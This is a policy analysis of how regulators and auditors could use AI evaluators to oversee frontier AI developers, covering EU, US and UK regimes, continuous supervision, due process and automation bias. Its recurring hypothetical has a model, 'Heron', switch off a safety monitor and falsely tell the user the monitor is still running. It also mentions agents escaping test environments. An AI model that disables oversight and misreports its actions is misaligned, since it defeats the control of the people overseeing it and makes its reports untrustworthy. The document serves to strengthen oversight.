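AI evaluators could allow small auditing firms to take on much larger jobs. One person would need nearly two working years to read Heron's 20,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. Reading only the 300 flagged transcripts and a random 500 of the others would take about 133 hours, or a little over three weeks. Scanning all 20,000 with AI would cost about £66,000 at the rate UK AISI paid for its scans, roughly £3.30 per transcript.

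The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring machine-readable summaries of developers' risk assessments. Cheaper audits could also bring more firms into the market, which would make it easier for an agency to assign auditors instead of letting developers choose.

But many auditors may rely on the same few AI models. If four IVOs use the same model, a kind of violation that the model misses could go unnoticed at every developer they audit. Replacing one of these IVOs with another wouldn't help, and choosing models from different companies would help only partly, since those models share many errors.

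An IVO could also have no financial ties to OpenAI and still use an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's products. The FRONTIER Act's conflict rules concern an IVO's funding, staff and leadership, and don't mention who supplies its AI. The Under Secretary could address this through the licensing plan, which must describe the IVO's technologies. The regulations could require each applicant to name its evaluator models, report their measured error rates and use at least one model that its client didn't make.

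Accreditation would therefore have to cover the tools as well as the firm. Bodies that accredit laboratories already use a suitable method called proficiency testing, in which many laboratories analyse samples whose contents the organiser knows. An agency could send every IVO the same set of transcripts with 300 planted violations. If one IVO found 270 and another 240, the gap would be too large to attribute to chance, and the agency could find out what the second IVO had missed.

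The test should cover the whole procedure, including the evaluator's instructions and the people who review its flags, because a good model can perform badly in a poor system. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities. To earn a biology endorsement, an IVO might have to pass a separate test with biology transcripts and show that it employs biologists to judge difficult cases.

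IVOs would also have to retake the test whenever the supplier updates the evaluator model. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, but without regular tests the agency might not notice in time. Desai describes an existing scheme from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing would suit evaluators whose underlying models change several times a year, although the scheme is not designed for frontier developers' safety frameworks.

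The FRONTIER Act would keep a person answerable for each report by requiring the IVO's lead partner, or an equivalent official, to certify that it is accurate and leaves out nothing important. If an AI evaluator had read most of the transcripts, that person would need to know how many violations it was likely to have missed before they could honestly sign.

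## What agencies do: powers, in-house testing and continuous supervision

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but taking it off the market requires legal power. Agencies differ widely in how much of this power they have and whether they do their own testing.

| Design | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Main use for an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Developers and their outside evaluators; the AI Office can also test | The AI Office, usually after release | Sorting filings and choosing what to investigate |
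| US testing agreements (voluntary) | CAISI | Not CAISI, though the White House has held back models by other means | Reading test records before release |
| UK testing (voluntary) | UK AISI | Not AISI | Finding flaws that a developer can reproduce and fix |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Secretary of Commerce | Reading internal records continuously |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent verification organisations | A regulator in the Commerce Department, which would have to approve each release | Rechecking the private testers' work |

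### The European AI Office

The AI Office has the broadest powers now in force. Christoph sets them out by article of the AI Act:

- Article 91 covers information. The office can demand technical documents, model reports and summaries of training data.
- Article 92 covers evaluation. If the documents leave questions open, or the office's scientific advisers formally warn of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
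- Article 93 covers corrective measures. The office can require a developer to follow the law or reduce a risk and, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Refusing to provide information or access can also lead to a fine. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet, Google's parent, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

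Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the office will often be dealing with one that people already use. A company that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, but if it has published the weights, a recall can't remove the copies other people have downloaded. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

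The office has called "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool for assessing compliance, Wilson Sonsini reports, and may use its formal powers if the talks don't resolve its concerns. This suits a small office, since many apparent gaps in a filing probably have a simple explanation. But a developer can also use the talks to buy time. Christoph warns that if they produce only vague assurances, developers will draw conclusions about how willing the office is to confront them.

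The AI Act also provides for a more formal "structured dialogue", in which a developer can offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission can make these legally binding and close the matter. An AI evaluator would be especially useful here, because the office could write a commitment as a test. For example, Northgate might promise that Heron will refuse certain questions about growing viruses at least 99% of the time. Each month, the office could send 3,000 such questions to the public version of Heron and have an evaluator mark the replies. If Northgate were keeping its promise, Heron would answer at most 30 on average and would be very unlikely to answer more than 45. Staff would still have to confirm the failures before accusing Northgate of breaking its commitment.

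The office also has some outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which had recently held its first meeting, and names the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as the office's lead scientific adviser. The panel can warn the office about a model, and its members can carry out evaluations, but as an advisory body, it is unlikely to do the daily reading.

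The Commission has put out a €9.08 million tender for tools, divided into six lots. Five concern particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The sixth is for an agentic evaluation interface, which is software for running tests on AI agents. The average lot is worth about €1.5 million, only a few times the cost of the computing credits in the Hugging Face investigation. The interface could still matter a great deal, because without its own way to run agents and record what they do, the office would have to rely on someone else's equipment whenever it used its power to evaluate a model.

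### Testers without the power to stop a model

CAISI has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. The Next Web points out that these agreements have no basis in statute and that a company can withdraw at any time. CAISI can't compel anyone to hand over documents, and a company that found a dangerous ability in its own model could legally skip the test and release the model anyway. Companies participate partly because they prefer voluntary cooperation to legislation.

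Yet in August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote that the US administration was regularly preventing frontier releases on unspecified criteria. If nobody outside the government knows the criteria, developers can't tell which CAISI findings would count against them, and even a very accurate AI evaluator might make no difference to whether a model is released.

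UK AISI also depends on cooperation, as Anthropic's refusal in September showed, so it needs to produce findings that companies want. A working attack that the developer can reproduce is usually more persuasive than a poor score, and it is most useful before release. AI evaluators can help by searching thousands of test records for the few that contain such an attack.

### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

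Two American proposals would link testing to the decision about a model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that developers would face civil penalties and that the government could use emergency powers against a model that posed a serious and immediate danger.

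These evaluators would have a legal right to be inside the company, unlike the groups that OpenAI has invited in. They would also monitor more than releases, because the draft would let CAISI limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. To enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would have to run the same tests on each internal version of a model and get the results within days, which would be hard without AI evaluators.

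Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the administration already does. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, had praised a different idea in September, which was to place independent monitors inside AI companies.

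The idea of compulsory testing before release predates both proposals. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have put the Department of Energy in charge of the testing.

Requiring approval before release makes an AI evaluator's false alarms more harmful. In Europe, a model stays on the market unless the AI Office acts, so missed violations do most of the harm. The MONITOR Act would keep a model off the market until the regulator acted, so false alarms would hold back harmless models too. Developers would press the regulator to flag fewer transcripts, which would make the evaluator miss more violations.

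An approval requirement also works only if the agency can keep up with new models, as the Institute for Security and Technology argues about a similar proposal. Suppose five developers each bring one model a quarter into internal use and later release it. If the agency tests each model at both stages, it runs 40 tests a year. A team that takes 20 business days per test can do about 12 a year, so the agency would need four teams, and even they would struggle if several models arrived at once. With fewer teams, the agency would have to delay safe models or approve some it had hardly tested.

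The institute suggests that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than testing by a new private industry. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion because there is no private market for testing yet. ARI proposes that the government do the testing at first, gradually hand it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops, and always keep its own authority to act.

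Hashim and colleagues see timing as the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which at least six new frontier models would probably appear. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, so for more than a year the Secretary might be able to stop a dangerous model but lack the evaluators needed to identify one.

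### What supervision adds

Peter Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues for regulatory supervision, in which the law gives an agency's staff the right to gather information and significant discretion over how they use their powers.

An ordinary regulator might check that Northgate filed its quarterly risk summary on time. A supervisor would read the summary, notice that Heron's blocked attempts to reach the internet had tripled, ask for the logs and question the engineers, even if no rule mentioned blocked attempts. This makes supervision harder to game, because preparing for the questions a company expects isn't enough.

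Wills accepts that supervisors have real power and sometimes little accountability. He would therefore use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He believes supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

Whether supervision could work is the most doubtful of these points. Bank supervisors have established measures of risk, but there is no agreed way to measure how safe a frontier model is. The same problem makes fixed rules even harder to write, however, and supervisors can at least change their questions as the methods improve.

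Banking also gives an idea of the effort involved. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Large banks send their supervisors daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. The supervisors mainly assess how well a bank manages its own risks, and look at the underlying data when a question is especially important or an answer seems wrong. An AI supervisor could similarly start by assessing how Northgate tests Heron, then repeat any test with a surprising result.

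Supervisors don't have to work at the company they oversee. US nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants, but British financial regulators usually don't station staff at banks. AI supervisors could also do most of their work remotely, but they would need to be on site to examine a model's internals.

The AI Office is the closest thing to a supervisor of frontier developers, because it has the right to information and much freedom to decide when to use that right. CAISI's staff can test only what the companies agree to.

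### Continuous supervision and the FINRA precedent

Under continuous supervision, an agency receives information all the time, not only around a release or an annual report. AI agents increase the need for this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites research on how an agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with the world, so the results of pre-release tests may no longer describe it. Continuous supervision is also needed because internal use begins before a release can prompt a review.

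US securities markets already have a working example. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates brokers, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. FINRA uses software to search far more trading records than people could read. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Brokers report their orders, changes, cancellations and trades in a standard format.
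2. Software connects the records that belong to the same order, even if it passed through several markets.
3. The software looks for suspicious patterns. In one known as layering, a trader places many orders to move the price, trades in the opposite direction, and cancels the original orders.
4. When the software finds such a pattern, it alerts an analyst, who can ask the broker for an explanation.
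5. If the explanation isn't convincing, investigators can open a case.

FINRA's software flags activity for analysts to review, but people decide whether anyone broke the rules. An AI regulator could divide the work the same way, but it would find it harder to get reliable data. A trade leaves records with the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and often an exchange, so a missing report is easy to notice. When a model is used inside a company, that company may have the only record of what it did. FINRA also searches mostly for known tricks, while the worst thing a new model does may be something nobody has thought to look for.

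A developer could send the agency a standard file every day. It might include how many agent runs the company's monitors flagged, how many times they blocked an attempt to leave a test environment, how long a person took to respond, and whether any safeguard changed. An ordinary program could then check the file for unusual numbers.

Suppose each developer's daily file contains 100 numbers, and the program raises a false alarm on 1% of them. That is one false alarm per developer per day, or 1,825 a year for five developers. At an hour each, checking them would take one person about a year. An AI evaluator could first read the logs behind each alarm and set aside those with an obvious innocent cause, such as a large new test. Staff would still have to check a sample of the alarms it set aside.

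The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would have CAISI do a limited kind of continuous monitoring. According to Rep. Whitesides, it would direct the centre to track how far AI systems can research and develop later AI models on their own. Much of that work happens between releases, so regulators who tested only finished products would learn of it late or not at all.

Financial regulators may take the approach further. The Mills Review, a 2026 report on AI in retail finance for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), recommended that the FCA build an AI-enabled supervisory model. In a passage quoted by Reed and colleagues, the review also warned that a regulator may be unable to identify who is responsible when AI makes decisions. Reed and colleagues argue that once firms let AI act on its own, reviewing what went wrong becomes an ineffective way to manage risk, and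 regulation has to become more active.

The FCA supervises banks and other financial firms, which often use models that another company built. The developer knows the model's weaknesses, which the bank may not, but doesn't know how each bank will use it. The FCA and an agency with access to the developer could together find problems that either might miss alone. If AI agents at six banks began making the same odd payments in one week, the FCA might notice the payments, and the other agency could check whether a model update had caused them.

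### Sorting filings and choosing whom to inspect

Sorting incoming documents would be a sensible first job for an AI evaluator at most agencies. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. An evaluator could group reports of the same fault, compare them with the developer's filings, and flag any contradictions for staff. Its mistakes would do limited harm as long as staff could still see every report and regularly read some that it had ranked low.

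Whistleblower reports need more care because the Commission has promised to keep them confidential. An open-weight model running on the office's own machines would be the safest choice, since a report from an OpenAI employee shouldn't pass through OpenAI's servers.

Using AI to choose whom to inspect is riskier, because errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose Northgate and a rival have equally serious problems, and half of the inspections at each company find a problem. If the agency inspects Northgate 18 times and the rival twice, it will have about nine findings against Northgate and one against the rival. A tool that scores companies by number of findings would rate Northgate nine times as risky, and the agency would send its inspectors back there.

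Dividing findings by the number of inspections would correct this, since the rate is 50% for both. But two inspections are too few to judge the rival reliably, so the agency should also inspect some companies at random. Otherwise it would learn very little about the companies its tool rated as safe.

The AI Office already has a rough way to set priorities. Christoph notes that developers who signed the Code of Practice can expect more trust, while others can expect more requests for information. But a signature is weak evidence of safety, so an AI evaluator could compare each signatory's filings with how its models behave in tests, and staff could look more closely at any whose filings didn't match.

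### Capture, cost and political control

Supervisors who deal with one company for years may come to see things its way, or hope for a job there. AI agencies are especially exposed to this problem, known as regulatory capture, because the pool of specialists is small. Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would shrink that pool further. The Next Web reports that the White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to lead CAISI, after four days, reportedly because of his connection to Anthropic.

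Rotation and waiting periods would help with supervisors as they would with auditors. An AI evaluator provides another check because it can apply the same criteria at every company, so managers can compare how supervisors respond to its flags. If the supervisors at one company dismiss 80% of the flags and those at another dismiss 30%, their managers should find out why. The reason might be innocent, such as a model whose writing style sets off false alarms.

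Cost is a weaker objection. With teams as large as the Federal Reserve's, an agency would need 75 to 100 people to supervise five developers. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, this would cost about $26 million to $35 million a year, excluding computing costs. That is far more than CAISI's regular funding of $10 million, but the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Rep. Obernolte. Financial regulators often charge the firms they supervise, and five developers could cover the higher figure by paying $7 million each. Cost would become a serious problem if dozens of companies could build frontier models, and the agency would then have to supervise most of them more lightly.

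The danger of political control is harder to dismiss. An agency that can read a company's secrets and stop its products could use this power to reward friends and punish critics. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* asks whether this has already happened. The government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 very differently even though they had similar capabilities, and Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down. The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had made it safe. The Next Web reports that the Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company refused to let it use Anthropic's models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

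Third Way still wants mandatory vetting, but with decisions based on evidence. AI evaluators could help by giving competing models the same tests. If GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 had similar results on record, officials would find it harder to justify different decisions about them. This would work only if the law tied decisions to published standards and let someone outside the administration see the comparison. Keeping the testing agency separate from the military would also help, because the military buys these models and has its own disputes with the companies. Without a formal system, the administration could keep using its informal power over companies.

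Staff might also stop questioning the evaluator. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people responsible for approving an AI system's suggestions will eventually rubber-stamp them, and they expect organisations to counter this through training and procedures. Without such measures, the agency's findings would be only as reliable as the evaluator, even though a person had signed each one.

An agency can test its staff much as it tests the evaluator. It could mix 50 deliberately wrong findings into a batch of 500 and count how many of the 50 the reviewers reject. If they reject 45, they are reading carefully, but if they reject only 15, they are mostly agreeing with the evaluator. The agency can also have reviewers judge some transcripts before they see the evaluator's answer, and have a few specialists run complete tests without it each year to keep their skills. These checks use up some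 of the time the evaluator saves.

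## How an AI finding becomes an official decision

An AI evaluator's finding has no legal force by itself. Before an agency can fine a developer or order changes to a model, its staff have to confirm the finding, notify the developer, show it the evidence and consider its reply. The agency must then give reasons that a court can review.

AI was already common in US enforcement when Karanicolas (2024) surveyed it in *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. The Securities and Exchange Commission used machine learning to flag suspicious filings for staff, and the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with software to select facilities for staff to inspect. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) cites a newer government inventory of 3,611 federal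 uses of AI, including 445 classed as high-impact.

### From a flag to a confirmed finding

Suppose the evaluator flags a transcript from another test, in which Heron had to make a program run faster. Heron found that a safety monitor was slowing the program down, switched it off, and told the user the monitor was still running.

A staff member reads the transcript, checks the test software's separate log to confirm that the monitor stopped, and makes sure the instructions didn't allow Heron to stop it. If the finding holds up, the agency can rely on the transcript and the log and no longer needs the evaluator's opinion.

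Many numerical findings work this way too. For example, Northgate promised that Heron would refuse at least 99% of certain questions about viruses, which allows about 30 answers in a test of 3,000. If the evaluator reports 60 answers, staff can read them all. If they confirm 52, the agency can prove the breach without knowing the evaluator's detection rate, because any answers the evaluator missed would only strengthen the case against Northgate. The agency would need that rate to declare that Heron had passed.

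If there are too many flags to read, staff can check a random sample. From 9,000 flagged conversations, they might read 400 and confirm 340, which would mean between about 7,300 and 8,000 of the flags were correct. The evaluator's accuracy matters to the case only when violations it missed could overturn the agency's claim, such as a claim that Heron is safer than a rival's model.

*Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Administrative Conference of the United States, 2024) recommends that agencies train staff who rely on such tools and make sure they can assess the outputs. It doesn't require a person to check every finding. But the US Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) that the procedure the government owes someone depends partly on the stakes and the risk of a mistake. In the first test of Heron, 90 of the 300 flags were false alarms, so a decision based on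 one unchecked flag would have had a 30% chance of being wrong. A check takes ten minutes, so an agency would struggle to justify skipping it.

### Notice and reply

Article 94 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives developers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights that companies have under EU product law. Those rights are in *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which requires an authority to state the exact grounds for an order, tell the company how to appeal, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before issuing the order. In an urgent case, the authority can act first but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the order.

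The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets a separate procedure for fines. The Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, with evidence attached. That should be enough time for Northgate to examine 52 replies from Heron. If the case involved thousands of transcripts, Northgate would probably need an extension, which it can request, or its own AI to read them.

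No US federal statute sets out a similar path for frontier models, so the Administrative Procedure Act's general rules for federal agencies would apply. If Congress adopted the MONITOR Act's licensing system, the agency would normally have to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing its licence. The exceptions are wilful violations and urgent threats to the public.

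The Administrative Conference of the United States also recommends that a notice specify whether an algorithmic tool provided "a meaningful basis" for the action. The EU procedure has no such explicit rule, but an agency should still disclose this, along with which evaluator and version it used and what people checked. Northgate could then look for known weaknesses in that evaluator instead of guessing how the agency found the transcript.

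### Disclosing the evidence without ruining the test

The developer needs to see the evidence to respond to it, but if its engineers see a secret test, they can train the next model to pass it. The European Commission can keep a test secret while it runs by making the developer switch off any logging that would record it. Once the Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings, it must provide the documents cited in them, though it can redact confidential information.

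The developer's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts normally get the rest of the file without redactions, but they can't share it with the developer. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that another EU draft from October also gives companies access to the file only through outside advisers.

This protects the test but somewhat weakens the defence. A Northgate engineer might quickly see that Heron had mistaken the safety monitor for a leftover process from an earlier job. An outside expert might miss this, and couldn't show the engineer a confidential file to check. The experts can ask the Commission for a version the developer is allowed to see, but it grants these requests only in exceptional cases.

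The right of access also excludes the Commission's internal documents. The regulation doesn't specify whether these include the evaluator's instructions and the flags that staff rejected. The Commission should let the outside experts see both, because many rejected flags might mean that the evaluator often misunderstands this kind of test.

US courts can similarly use protective orders, which would let a judge and the developer's experts see the test but keep it from the public. In *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the Administrative Conference of the United States accepted that agencies may withhold details of enforcement tools to prevent gaming, but noted that deciding individual cases may require more openness. Karanicolas would allow secrecy only when disclosure would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest.

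An agency can limit the damage by disclosing only the test items it relies on. In the virus example, it would give Northgate the 52 questions that Heron answered and keep the other 2,948. But Heron did well on those 2,948, so reusing them alone would make the next test too easy. The agency would have to replace the 52 with new questions of similar difficulty, and should write spares before it brings a case.

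### Reproducing a result after an update

Northgate will probably try to reproduce the finding. If Heron switches off the monitor in 4% of runs, a single rerun has a 96% chance of showing nothing wrong. A hundred reruns have a 98% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. The agency should therefore repeat the test many times before notifying Northgate, and report how often the behaviour occurred, so that one clean run can't discredit the finding.

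Updates are a bigger problem because, by the time of a hearing, Northgate may have changed Heron and the evaluator's supplier may have retired the evaluator. EU cases can take many years. The European Commission generally has five years after an infringement ends to impose a fine, but each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court, so the Commission might have to defend a 2026 test in 2036.

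Losing the target model is a bigger problem than losing the evaluator, because nobody can then test Northgate's explanation. The same problem arose when OpenAI locked away the main model in the Hugging Face breach. Losing the evaluator matters little if people have confirmed the finding from the transcript. The EU regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, but it doesn't explicitly require developers to keep old versions. An agency should therefore order the developer to preserve the exact version as soon as staff confirm a serious finding. The agency should also keep its own copy of the instructions, settings, tool results and logs, especially if it made the developer turn off logging, because no other record may exist.

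### Reasons and appeal

An AI evaluator can write a fluent explanation for anything it flags, but Caputo warns that the explanation may not reflect what actually produced the result, and may even cite evidence that doesn't exist. Officials should therefore write the reasons themselves from the evidence. A court can check whether Heron switched off a monitor after an instruction to leave it running, but it can do little with an evaluator's score of nine out of ten for the transcript.

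Some of the reasons for a decision can't come from a model. For example, deciding how many dangerous answers in 3,000 are too many is a choice about acceptable risk. An agency that hides this choice in an evaluator's settings makes a political judgement look like a technical result, which Caputo calls value laundering.

A model's behaviour also doesn't prove that its developer broke the law. The EU can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent infringement, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. To fine Northgate, the Commission would need evidence of what the company knew and did, such as an internal test that had found the same behaviour months earlier. By contrast, an order to reduce a risk requires that an official evaluation has already raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, according to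 the European Commission's *Article 93*.

The law may be unclear even when the facts are clear. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. An AI evaluator can help establish what the agents did, but even a better evaluator wouldn't settle whether the Act applies.

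A developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. In the US, a court can overturn an agency's decision as arbitrary, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts no longer defer to the agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) moved certain civil penalties from agencies' own tribunals to federal courts with juries. If that ruling covers AI fines, the agency might have to persuade jurors with no technical training, who would find a transcript much easier to follow than an evaluator's error statistics.

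### Auditing the agency's own AI

Caputo proposes changes to US administrative law so that courts can review decisions made with AI. Each agency would keep a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system it relies on in making rules or deciding cases. An AI evaluator's dossier would record what the evaluator does, who reviews its output, where its data came from, how well it performed in tests, and how people had tried to fool it. It would also include a log of changes, the name of the responsible official, and any limits the supplier had put on inspection. The dossier would become part of the official record, so Northgate could cite any gaps in it against the agency.

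Small updates would only go into the log. A "material" change would require the agency to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effect. To decide whether an update is material, Caputo would look at whether it changes the outcomes, the reasoning, the effect on different groups or the system's basic design. If a new version of the evaluator caught 276 of 300 planted violations instead of 270, but flagged 150 of 5,000 harmless transcripts instead of 50, the change should count as material because it would triple the false alarm rate while only slightly improving detection.

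Courts would then apply what Caputo calls deference to audit. If the agency had kept its dossier and had tested and monitored the system, and an independent party had verified this, a court would presume the technical part of the agency's decision was reasonable. A developer could still win by identifying a specific flaw. Without a proper audit, courts would review the decision more sceptically.

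This works better for sorting 20,000 transcripts than for making a finding against Northgate. Caputo's main examples are high-volume decisions, such as those on disability claims, where one audit can cover a huge number of cases. An agency that oversees five developers makes few formal decisions, and people can examine the evidence for each. An audit might show that the evaluator's flags are right 95% of the time, but the flag against Northgate could still be among the 5% that are wrong, so a court shouldn't presume that a particular finding is correct just because the tool usually is.

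It's also unclear who should do the auditing. Caputo suggests combining internal units, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and central review of the most important systems. CAISI could help audit other agencies' AI, but someone else would need to audit its own evaluator. The White House budget office might run the central review, but it would be a poor choice for frontier AI because of concerns about political control over which models reach the market. GAO works for Congress and would be more independent, though Caputo notes it would need more technical staff.

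Caputo accepts that the plan could fail by adding another layer of paperwork. It works only if audit costs grow more slowly than the systems' complexity, which nobody has yet shown. If a court found a flaw in an evaluator, Caputo would often have the court send the decisions that relied on it back for correction instead of cancelling them all. Decisions based on evidence that people had confirmed would be the easiest to save.

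### How UK regulators test their tools

Some British regulators already test their AI tools before wider use. The members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) are the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In June 2026, the forum published what the four had learned from a year of sharing their methods (DRCF, 2026).

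Several of them have built a basic test procedure. Staff define the task, then give the tool test questions and the documents it needs. They compare its output with reference answers for accuracy, style (including citations) and substance, and the tool passes if it reaches a set threshold. Staff also check that a finished prompt works on documents other than those they used to develop it.

The regulators found that these tests were repeatable and quickly exposed a tool's limits. But the reference answers take a long time to write, and the method works best when staff can easily specify what a good answer looks like. It would therefore suit a tool that extracts incident dates from developers' reports better than one that looks for deception in transcripts. The forum gave no thresholds or error rates, so other agencies that copy the procedure can't tell how strict it is.

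The CMA has gone furthest in using such a tool for enforcement. Its AI agents go through online purchases as a customer would and look for tricks such as fees that appear only at checkout. This helped it open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to 100 others. In an FCA pilot, language models posed as consumers to find websites that make tasks such as cancelling a subscription needlessly hard. The models were fast but sometimes misread web pages, and the FCA concluded that people still had to check the results. The FCA's 2026/27 programme uses generative AI to review documents but leaves regulatory decisions to people, according to Digital Watch's *FCA outlines AI-driven plan to modernise financial regulation*.

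### How much human judgement each use needs

The human role should grow with the harm that a mistake could do.

| Use of the AI finding | Harm if it is wrong | What people should do |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting and prioritising | Staff waste time or overlook a problem | Check samples, including low-ranked items |
| Opening an inquiry | The developer has to answer unnecessary questions | Read the flagged record and decide whether it needs an explanation |
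| Finding a breach | An unjustified fine and damage to the developer's reputation | Prove the case from the original evidence, with a second person checking it independently |
| Blocking a release | A safe model stays off the market | Repeat the test, have a senior official sign the order, and review it quickly |

An inquiry needs only a reasonable suspicion, because the developer can clear up a misunderstanding by answering. If staff had to prove a breach before asking for the logs, they would often lack the evidence. A person should still decide whether to open an inquiry, because answering can take a company weeks. If the agency sent a question for every flag, developers would soon stop taking its questions seriously.

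A finding of breach needs the most careful human review, and the agency usually has time for it. The second reader shouldn't see the evaluator's verdict or the first reader's notes before reaching their own conclusion. If the two readers disagree about whether Heron's instructions allowed it to stop the monitor, the rule was probably unclear, and a fine would be hard to defend.

Blocking a release is harder because there may be little time. The European Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and evidence that appears to show an infringement. CCIA Europe, a technology industry group, objected to the draft of this power, but it stayed in the final text. The group argued in its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) that the AI Act doesn't allow such measures against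 general-purpose models and that the draft gave developers no right to be heard.

Article 94 of the AI Act applies the rule that a company must get a hearing after an urgent order, so the complaint about hearings is weaker than it looks. The courts would have to decide whether the Commission has the power at all. In September, a Commission spokesman called restricting or recalling models a step for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

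Even in an emergency, two people can read the decisive transcripts and staff can rerun the test within hours. The official who signs the order should explain in writing why the agency can't wait ten working days for the developer's reply. The order should expire after a short period, perhaps ten working days, unless the official renews it after hearing from the developer. Weaker evidence can justify a short delay if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

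### Do people just approve what the tool says?

All of this depends on people using their own judgement. Karanicolas considers a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review isn't always meaningful. Experiments have found large effects from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped, but an agency can't assume that hiring specialists will be enough to catch an AI system's mistakes.

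People also overlook what a tool fails to report. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. An agency could face the same problem when staff read transcripts that the evaluator passed as harmless. The agency should mix these with flagged transcripts and hide the labels, so staff don't begin by expecting to find nothing.

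In a later experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports Caputo's suggestion that officials should write reasons for the most serious decisions instead of clicking "approve". In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the advice. Adding an explanation to the advice worked less well. None of these experiments involved regulators, so an agency would still have to test its own reviewers with planted errors.

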